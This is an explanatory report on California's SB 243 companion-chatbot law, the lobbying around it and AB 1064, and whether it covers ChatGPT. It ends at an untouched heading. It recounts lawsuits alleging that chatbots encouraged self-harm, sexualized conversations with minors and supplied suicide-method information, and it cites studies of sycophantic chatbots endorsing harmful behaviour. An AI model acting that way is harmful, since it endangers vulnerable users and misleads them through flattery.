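# California's SB 243 companion chatbot law and its application to ChatGPT

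## What does SB 243 require, and why was it written?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that answers people in a human-like way, can meet some of their social needs and can sustain a relationship with them across conversations. Replika, one of the best-known companion chatbots, offers users an artificial friend or partner. Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have made, often borrowed from games, anime and television. Many people also confide in general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion.

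California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) sets rules for operators, the people or companies that make a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. State Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York had already passed a law on AI companions, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, California's was the first to include protections specifically for minors.

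### The deaths behind the law

Cases involving Character.AI's chatbots prompted SB 243. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a character from a television series. *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 8 April 2025, recounts the wrongful-death suit that followed in federal court. According to the suit, Sewell had withdrawn from his ordinary life, the conversations had become highly sexualized, and he had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. The analysis also describes a 17-year-old with autism whose mother found that Character.AI chatbots had brought up self-harm and goaded him to fight his parents' rules. Senator Padilla, who introduced the bill, told the committee that the Florida death had made the danger to children evident.

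Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in the same month as the hearing. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, about seven weeks before Newsom signed the bill. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and, in the complaint's words, "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block certain requests and used it for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyers say that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to market. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), they said they expected to show that the company's own safety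 team had objected to the release.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to OpenAI, Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later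 chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The Raine case has not reached a decision on who was responsible. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among them. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), and the litigation may last for years. The new judge, Ethan P. Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) still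 described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Adam's parents base their claims on older law (wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence), not on SB 243, which was still a bill before the legislature when he died.

### What operators owe every user

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) added six sections, 22601 to 22606, to the state's Business and Professions Code. Section 22601 contains the definitions, and most of the duties are in section 22602.

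An operator must tell users, in a "clear and conspicuous" notice, that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. Adults must get this notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. The April 2025 version of Padilla's bill was much stricter and would have required a notice at the start of every interaction and again every three hours, whatever the user's age. New York's law has a similar rule.

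The second duty is to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. An operator without one may not let its chatbot engage with users. Under the protocol, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must show a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

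The statute doesn't specify how well the protocol has to work. It sets no acceptable error rate and requires no testing or outside check. The April version would have required regular third-party audits, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial on SB 243 and similar rules, objects to this lack of verification. Its example is a distressed adolescent who turns to a chatbot late at night because it seems more available than a parent or clinician. That user's protection depends on how the chatbot behaves in the conversation, and an operator can have its disclosures and documents in order without showing that the chatbot behaves safely. The Raine case gives the objection some support because, if OpenAI's count is right, Adam died even though ChatGPT had pointed him toward help more than 100 times.

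Finally, section 22604 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The disclosure must appear on the app, the website or wherever else people use the chatbot. Adults get the warning too, and the statute does not prescribe its wording.

### What operators owe minors

Three further duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, a condition open to considerable dispute. Adam's Law (SB 1119), signed on 10 September 2026, replaces these rules with stricter ones, most of which apply from July 2027.

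When operators know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is interacting with AI, even if no one would be misled. They must also show a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, telling the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must provide these reminders "by default", which suggests that someone may be able to switch them off, but the law does not specify who. It also does not specify how long a pause must be to end a "continuing" interaction and restart the three-hour period.

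The last duty is to take reasonable measures against visual material of sexually explicit conduct and against the chatbot "directly stating" that the minor should engage in such conduct. Sexual role-play in text seems to fall outside this duty if the chatbot never tells the minor to do anything. That gap is notable because the suit over Sewell Setzer's death included complaints about sexualized conversation.

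### The annual reports

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department, and the office must post data from the reports on its website. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year. The first reports should cover 2026, so operators have needed to keep count since the law took effect. Reports must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users, and for stopping the chatbot from responding with content about suicidal ideation or actions. Section 22603 forbids operators to include anything else, in particular any personal information about users.

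A count of referrals is hard to interpret. A high count could mean that many users were in distress, that the operator's detection was good, or that it was oversensitive and sent hotline numbers to people who didn't need them. The public cannot calculate a rate without the number of users or conversations. The reports also omit the most important cases, where a user expressed suicidal thoughts and received no referral. The April 2025 version of the bill would have required more informative figures on how often the operator detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself.

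That history may explain an odd sentence at the end of section 22603, which requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." The final reports don't include any such measurement, so the sentence looks like a leftover from the earlier version, although it still binds operators. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the statute defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation." A company has to decide whether a dark joke, a song lyric or a question for a school essay counts as suicidal ideation. The think tank also raises a privacy concern, because detecting suicidal thoughts may require operators to analyze conversations and store sensitive inferences about users' mental health.

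### What an injured user can recover

Section 22605 creates a private right of action, so an injured person can sue without waiting for the state to act. The plaintiff must have suffered an "injury in fact", meaning some real harm, as a result of the violation. The plaintiff can seek an injunction (a court order to stop the violation), reasonable attorney's fees and costs, and damages equal to the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

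If an operator knows a user is 15, and the user chats for ten hours without a pause and never sees a reminder, the operator has missed three reminders, due by the end of the third, sixth and ninth hours. The minimum damages are $3,000 if each missed reminder is a violation (3 × $1,000), or $1,000 if the whole episode is a single violation. The operator owes either this minimum or the harm the user can prove, whichever is greater. If the user can prove $2,000 of harm, the operator owes $3,000 for three violations or $2,000 for one. If the user can prove $50,000, the operator owes $50,000 either way.

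The text supports counting either three violations or one. The duty to notify "at least every three hours" seems to arise again each time, which favors three. But operators must provide the reminder "by default", which describes a product setting, so a company that never built the feature could argue that it failed only once. A court might also count by conversation or by day, since the statute does not define "violation." The answer matters most to users whose injury is real but small or hard to value in money. A user who was not harmed by the ten-hour session recovers nothing, however the violations are counted.

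Section 22606 makes these remedies cumulative, so SB 243 does not shield an operator from claims under other laws. A family in the Raines' position could still sue for negligence or a defective product, and add a claim under SB 243 if the facts supported it.

### Do the reminders help?

Padilla argued that companion chatbots are "uniquely addictive" and that children are especially vulnerable to them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee presented the notices as a way to counteract this. Its analysis quoted OpenAI's concern that people who attribute human qualities to a chatbot may trust it too much and need human company less. On this view, regularly reminding users that the chatbot is a machine should make them less likely to become attached to it or fall under its influence.

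Two large experiments from 2026 cast doubt on the part about influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, whether they thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong lowered trust but did not make people less susceptible to the advice.

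In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how a chatbot arguing for a political position affected the opinions of 1,500 adults in Britain. Without a label, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent AI label made almost no difference (13.1 points), probably because 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. A third group also learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and how it had been told to do so, and their opinions moved by 6.3 points. People seem to benefit from hearing what a chatbot is trying to do, but SB 243 does not require operators to tell them.

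Both experiments involved a single short conversation, and neither looked at minors or at attachment that builds over months. The evidence on attachment is thinner. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, lasted 21 days and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But users who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This offers the sponsors some support, since a reminder that made the chatbot seem less human might weaken those effects, though the trial did not test whether a reminder can do that.

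Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, doubt that reminders help and think they may do harm. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are not talking to a person and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not human and will not judge them, and confiding deepens the attachment. For people who are isolated, a reminder that their one source of support is not a person could worsen their loneliness and, in extreme cases, might feed suicidal thoughts. Their opinion paper draws on earlier studies and does not measure the harm they fear. They accept that reminders may be useful in less emotional conversations and want research into when to send them and when to hold them back. SB 243 requires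 the reminder after three hours even if the user is in the middle of a crisis.

Most evidence on the other half of the message, the advice to take a break, comes from studies of technology other than chatbots. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), participants' average phone use fell from about 41.4 hours to 39 hours, or 6%, during a week of notifications about their use. It rose to 42.4 hours the week after the notifications stopped. A much smaller study, *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), compared a plain break reminder with three more engaging alternatives. Nine of its 16 participants ranked the reminder last for long-term use, and some called it monotonous and easy to ignore.

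A break reminder may therefore shorten some long sessions a little, while the statement that the chatbot is not human probably changes little for users who already know it. The April 2025 bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics singled out that rule when it backed the bill, but the legislature later removed it. The weak evidence for reminders also matters in the lawsuits that SB 243 allows, because a plaintiff who sues over a missed reminder has to show that its absence caused an injury. An operator can cite these experiments to argue that the reminder would have made no difference.

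## Why did Newsom sign SB 243 and veto AB 1064, and who lobbied for what?

In September 2025 California's legislature sent Governor Newsom two bills on companion chatbots. SB 243 let minors use them but required notices and a crisis protocol. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause them certain serious harms. On 13 October Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, saying that AB 1064 might cut young people off from AI altogether. Lima-Strong (2025), citing two people who knew of the talks, reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that Newsom's office was involved in SB 243's final amendments. That involvement probably also influenced his decision.

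### How SB 243 lost its audits

Senator Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 28 to 5 on 3 June. The 3 July version was still strict. The California Legislature's floor analysis of that version, *SB 243* (2025), lists the independent audits, the rule on rewards, the fuller annual reports and the regular notices for every user.

LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) shows no further amendments until 4 September, six days before the Assembly voted, so the legislature must have dropped or narrowed all of these in that one round. The California Legislature's analysis of the amended version already describes the narrower notice and the separate duties toward known minors that became law. The late amendments also exempted some video game chatbots and smart speakers, but they added some protection too. The July analysis mentions no rule on sexual material for minors, and the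 crisis protocol it describes covers only what users express. The final law includes such a rule, and its protocol also covers what the chatbot produces.

The tech industry had asked for much of this. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had joined other associations in telling the Assembly that general-purpose AI did not need periodic reminders, and that the reports and audits would be expensive and reduce little risk. There is direct evidence of influence on the audits, because TechNet later wrote that the requirement was removed from SB 243 "following industry engagement," in a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). For the other changes, the only evidence is that they match what the coalition wanted. The legislature kept the private right of action, although TechNet and its allies wanted the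 attorney general to be the only enforcer and argued that private lawsuits would punish companies for a glitch that delayed one reminder.

The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 33 to 3. By then, several early supporters had withdrawn their backing. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, did so in the last days. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had backed the bill in April, warned that without audits it could become "an empty gesture rather than meaningful policy." Padilla told Lima-Strong that he would have liked the strongest possible protections, but that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it.

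### What AB 1064 would have banned

The legislature also narrowed AB 1064, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the original bill would have banned social scoring and some facial recognition for children, made developers classify their systems by risk, and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information. Amendments on 5 September, the day after SB 243 was amended, limited the bill to companion chatbots. They also removed the rule on training data and the protections for whistleblowers, according to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

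Only one prohibition remained. A company could not make a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, or putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

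The phrase "foreseeably capable" mattered so much because it made AB 1064 depend on what a chatbot could do, while most of SB 243's duties concern what the operator does, such as maintaining a protocol or taking reasonable measures. Chatbots compose a new reply to each message, so developers can make harmful replies rare but cannot rule them out. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every million conversations with teenagers. Over 10 million conversations, that makes about ten failures, which a developer who has tested the system can foresee. Read strictly, AB 1064 would have forbidden the company to offer that chatbot to any minor. A more lenient court might have asked whether a reasonable developer would still expect the harm with safeguards in place, and might then have accepted a one-in-a-million risk. With penalties of $25,000 per violation, few companies would want to risk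 the stricter reading.

### Does the reason for the veto hold up?

Newsom wrote that AB 1064 might unintentionally cause a "total ban on the use of these products by minors," and that California could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it. Industry groups had made the same argument. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had warned in *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) that the bill would keep adolescents from many chatbots. Its state policy director, Megan Stokes, objected in Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* that AB 1064 treated everyone under 18 alike, whereas many such laws have separate rules for teenagers and younger children.

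Supporters answered that companies could comply by making their products safe. Bauer-Kahan said the bill basically required chatbots for children to be "safe by design." Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would have enforced the law, also urged Newsom to sign it.

AB 1064 did not ban AI for minors. Its definition covered systems that simulate a humanlike relationship by retaining personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions. A tutoring program that did neither would seem to fall outside it, and a company could perhaps have built a version of its chatbot for minors without those features. But Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, a trade group with funding from Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool outside the definition. His article circulated in the weeks before the final votes and may have addressed the wording before the September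 amendments.

Newsom's worry was reasonable for general-purpose assistants that remember their users, mainly because of the item on validation. Flattery is a much more common failure than encouraging self-harm. The Assembly privacy committee's 2026 analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human respondents did. On a strict reading, few if any of the leading chatbots could have met that part of the test, and the easiest way to comply would have been to turn minors away.

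About two weeks after the veto, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 in response to lawsuits, though no law required it. This supports Newsom's prediction that a company under legal pressure might shut minors out. It also supports the bill's backers, because it suggests that a company at the center of the scandal could not easily make its product safe for children. Newsom was right that AB 1064 might have kept minors off some widely used chatbots, but "total ban" is stronger than the bill's text supports.

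Newsom could have signed both bills. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped he would. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with the industry over bereaved families. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger."

### Who lobbied, and what they spent

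Child-safety groups initially supported SB 243 and several technology groups opposed it, but the two sides had almost swapped positions by the time the bills reached the governor.

| Organization | SB 243 as passed | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Withdrew support | Sponsored it |
| Tech Oversight | Withdrew support | Supported |
| American Academy of Pediatrics, California | Withdrew support | Supported |
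| CCIA | Supported, after opposing earlier versions | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | Supported | Opposed |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed |
| American Innovators Network | Opposed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Praised it after the signing | No known public position |

CCIA told CalMatters it changed its mind because the amended SB 243 would make children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products." Groups that feared AB 1064 had come to see SB 243 as the safer alternative. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, still asked Newsom to veto both bills. It said small companies would struggle to absorb the private lawsuits SB 243 allows. Among the big companies, *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots* (Wong and Christopher, 2025) reports that Meta opposed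 AB 1064.

Lima-Strong reviewed the state's lobbying disclosures for the first half of 2025. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. On the other side, Common Sense Media reported a little over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The four industry groups outspent the two advocacy groups by roughly five to one, not counting what technology companies spent themselves. Every group was also lobbying on other legislation, so it isn't possible to tell from these totals how much they spent on the chatbot bills.

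In the three months before the final votes, the American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital ads about California politics. More than two dozen of the ads attacked AB 1064, often with the message that it would take useful tools from students and teachers. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads against the bill.

Tech Oversight California, an opponent of the technology companies, estimated that they and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in the first six months of the session, a figure that covers a set of AI bills. Bauer-Kahan later said that social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the session's last week. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reported that her number was hard to verify but that she had a point. Google spent over $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025, and Meta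 spent nearly $5 million. Both increased their spending sharply in the second half of the year and listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on.

### What OpenAI did in 2025

OpenAI's known public comment on SB 243 came after Newsom signed it. Spokesperson Jamie Radice said that California was setting "clear guardrails" and helping to shape a more responsible approach across the country.

OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on AB 1064. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) accuses the company in its headline of lobbying against the bill, but Bauer-Kahan's statement below the headline blames "the tech industry" and gives no example of anything OpenAI did. OpenAI did belong to TechNet, which openly fought AB 1064 and worked for the veto, but that membership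 doesn't show that OpenAI lobbied on its own account.

OpenAI was generally cool toward state regulation at the time. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, an August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked on OpenAI's behalf that companies be able to satisfy state law by following federal and international frameworks. Forlini (2026) recalls in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI was also arguing that separate state laws would create confusion and too heavy a burden.

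### The detour through the ballot

In his veto message, Newsom promised to work with legislators in 2026 on a bill that built on SB 243. Without waiting for that bill, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, each proposed a measure for the November 2026 ballot. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act and campaigned for it together. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the combined measure, and Steyer said that competing proposals would only have confused voters.

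The measure would have required age assurance, parental controls, annual risk assessments and independent audits. The attorney general would have enforced it with financial penalties. Common Sense Media's summary does not mention a right for families to sue.

Critics objected both to the measure's content and to the use of a ballot measure. In March, child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California." Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of five associations, complained that ballot measures would have limited the legislature's role and shut out other interested parties. California's legislature generally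 cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it, so any flaws could have been hard to fix. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign.

### How SB 1119 passed

Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel bill by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, AB 2023, built on the framework of the ballot measure. They restored the independent audits that Padilla had dropped the year before. Unlike AB 1064, they let minors use companion chatbots as long as operators took a long list of precautions. The Senate passed SB 1119 39–0 on 19 May.

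The Chamber of Commerce and its allies, including CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), welcomed that approach but opposed the bill unless it was amended. In an April letter, they said companies could not predict what would cause "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child" when "child" covered everyone up to 17. They also objected that each missed notice would count as a separate violation. TechNet argued that California should first see how SB 243 worked, and that operators would face two different sets of rules on the same reminders. The overlap was a reasonable concern, and the final law addresses it by replacing SB 243's rules for minors. On the other side, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the group Parent Collective wanted SB 1119 to borrow from a New York bill that used AB 1064's language.

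OpenAI took part in the negotiations, and Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's authors. One of Forlini's sources described moments of "intense negotiation" but could not disclose the most disputed points. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved." Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the bill's requirements.

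In June, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) described the bill as letting any child who suffered actual harm sue for actual and punitive damages. The last important changes, made on Friday 28 August, narrowed when families could sue, according to a Politico report relayed by Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Politico also reported that Altman had tried to speak with Newsom that week to influence the legislation. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week, and OpenAI would not comment on the record.

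On the day of the amendments, OpenAI wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. No available evidence shows that the company traded its support for weaker provisions on family lawsuits, though the timing raises the question. Business groups had been objecting to the bill's liability rules since April, and several other companies took part in the negotiations.

In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), its letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued for keeping persistent conversational memory, a chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones. The July version of the bill would have turned this feature off for every child whose parent had not agreed to it. OpenAI called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers because it helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns, and praised legislators for trying to preserve responsible uses of it. The company also presented ChatGPT for Teens, which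 it had launched ten days earlier, as already providing automatic protections for 13- to 17-year-olds. Supporting the bill may have been easier for OpenAI than it would have been a year before, because it had already built some of what the bill would require.

The legislature passed SB 1119 on 31 August, and O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, urged Newsom to sign it. Newsom signed it on 10 September, along with 12 other bills on children's safety online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). In a statement from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, Matthew and Maria Raine, whose lawsuit against OpenAI was still pending, thanked the legislature for passing the law named after their son.

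## Does SB 243 cover ChatGPT, and who can enforce it?

SB 243 very probably covers the consumer version of ChatGPT, because it defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, regardless of the purpose its maker designed or marketed it for. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it considers ChatGPT covered. Only people who suffer an injury can sue under SB 243, and it is unclear whether anyone has.

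### How ChatGPT fits the definition

A companion chatbot must have a natural language interface, meaning that people can use it by writing or speaking as they normally would. It must also give "adaptive, human-like responses." ChatGPT clearly meets both requirements.

The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs," a phrase the statute does not define. The California Legislature's July 2025 committee analysis traced the phrase to psychologist Abraham Maslow's writing on the human drive to belong, which people usually satisfy through friends, partners and family. TechNet had asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews would count. According to the analysis, it typically would not, because a practice interview is not a core social relationship.

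ChatGPT can do much more than that. The same analysis cites a New York Times profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after telling it to act like a neglectful boyfriend. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026) recounts that OpenAI noticed signs of attachment in early tests of GPT-4o, when users said things like "This is our last day together." It is less clear how common such use is. In one survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, only a small group used it as a companion, but researchers who analyzed a million ChatGPT logs found that sexual role-play was the second most popular use. Coverage does not depend on how common such use is, because a chatbot that meets the social needs of even a few users is capable of meeting them.

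The definition names two features after the word "including": human-like traits and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions." If "including" introduces examples, as it usually does in statutes, a chatbot might qualify without both features, but if it introduces requirements, the chatbot needs both. ChatGPT seems to meet even the stricter reading, because it talks in the first person and its memory carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. TechNet questioned whether drawing on earlier conversations amounts to sustaining a relationship, but according to the July analysis, recalling past conversations is fundamental to how real relationships develop. A user can turn memory off, but that probably makes no difference because the definition concerns what the system can do.

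*California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, reads the definition even more broadly, suggesting that a model probably qualifies if users can prompt it to seem human and it can hold a conversation of several turns. That reading may be too broad, because SB 243 requires reminders every three hours during "continuing" interactions, which implies that an interaction is a whole session rather than a single message. A chatbot that forgot everything between sessions would therefore have a better argument than ChatGPT for falling outside the law.

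According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether it meets California's definition, unless one of the exclusions applies. ZwillGen, another law firm, makes a similar point by contrasting SB 243 with the European Union's AI Act, which applies according to a system's intended purpose. New York's law is narrower than California's, covering software that a company designs, markets or optimizes to simulate a sustained relationship and that asks users unprompted emotional questions. OpenAI would have a stronger case that ChatGPT falls outside New York's definition.

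### Which chatbots do the exclusions leave out?

SB 243 excludes bots "used only" for customer service, a business's operational purposes, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance. The July 2025 version excluded only customer service bots, and the September amendments added the other uses. Two other exclusions, for certain video game characters and stand-alone smart speakers, do not apply to ChatGPT.

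Many people use consumer ChatGPT for productivity, but they also use it for advice, company and role-play, so it doesn't fall under the exclusion for bots used "only" for purposes such as productivity. OpenAI is the operator because it makes ChatGPT available to users in California.

If an employer gives its staff an assistant for searching company files and summarizing reports, the exclusion should apply as long as they use it only for work. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* advised businesses to consider limiting what their chatbots can do or documenting that their main purpose is customer service or technical support. Elsewhere, the firm warned that a business chatbot could be covered if people can also use it for companionship. That probably overstates the risk, because although the definition depends on what a chatbot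 can do, the exclusion depends on how people use it. An assistant that could comfort a lonely employee still qualifies for the exclusion if nobody uses it that way. The case is harder if an employee starts confiding in it. SB 1119 exempts chatbots that an entity offers exclusively to its own personnel for use at work, but SB 243 has no such exemption.

**Other companies' apps built on OpenAI models.** The company that offers the app to consumers is the operator, even if the app relies mostly on another company's AI, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. Crowell & Moring gives the example of an education platform whose "study buddy" offers students emotional support and ongoing dialogue. If that counts as a companion chatbot, the education company needs its own crisis protocol and must report its own referrals. It cannot assume that OpenAI's safeguards meet its duties. OpenAI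 is probably not an operator here, because it supplies the model to the company and does not offer the app to users. However, SB 243 does not say that a chatbot can have only one operator.

### The case against coverage

The California Legislature's July 2025 analysis of SB 243 calls the inclusion of general-purpose models "essential." It also contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products that companies explicitly market as companions, such as Replika. The September floor analysis contains the same contrast, which is one argument against coverage because, read alone, it suggests that lawmakers had only the companion products in mind. But the contrast describes how companies sell their products and does not limit the law. The September analysis also lists the death of a teenager who used ChatGPT among the incidents behind the bill, and refers readers to the July analysis for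 a fuller account.

A better argument that SB 243 doesn't cover ChatGPT rests on the word "platform." The law defines an operator as someone who offers a companion chatbot platform, and a platform as something that lets a user engage with "companion chatbots," in the plural. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) reads this to mean that SB 243 applies only where a platform offers several chatbots, which describes Character.AI better than ChatGPT. But the same document states that ChatGPT "can also be" a companion chatbot, citing Altman's promotion of ChatGPT as something that can "act like a friend." The argument would probably fail, because California's codes generally treat the plural as including the singular. Even if a court accepted it, ChatGPT might still count as a platform because it has offered a store of custom chatbots.

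The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious than the law firms. It warns that coverage may depend on subjective interpretations, such as whether repeated contact counts as "sustained," and that companies with general-purpose products may face continuing uncertainty. This is a fair concern for borderline products, but ChatGPT falls well within the definition because of its memory and its users' attachments to it.

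TechNet, a tech industry group whose members include OpenAI, wrote in its letter on SB 1119 that SB 243's definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the letter in July 2026. TechNet was asking for looser rules, so it had a reason to stress the definition's breadth, and its view does not bind OpenAI. Still, it was describing the definition as enacted, which already included the wider exclusions.

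OpenAI's support for SB 1119, which borrows SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, also implies that SB 243 covers ChatGPT. The praise for preserving ChatGPT's memory, which O'Leary repeated in her statement, would make little sense if SB 1119 did not apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI's support is not an admission about SB 243, which defines an operator slightly differently. But the legislature named SB 1119 after a boy who had used ChatGPT, so it would be strange if the shared definition of a companion chatbot excluded it.

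### When does OpenAI know that a user is a minor?

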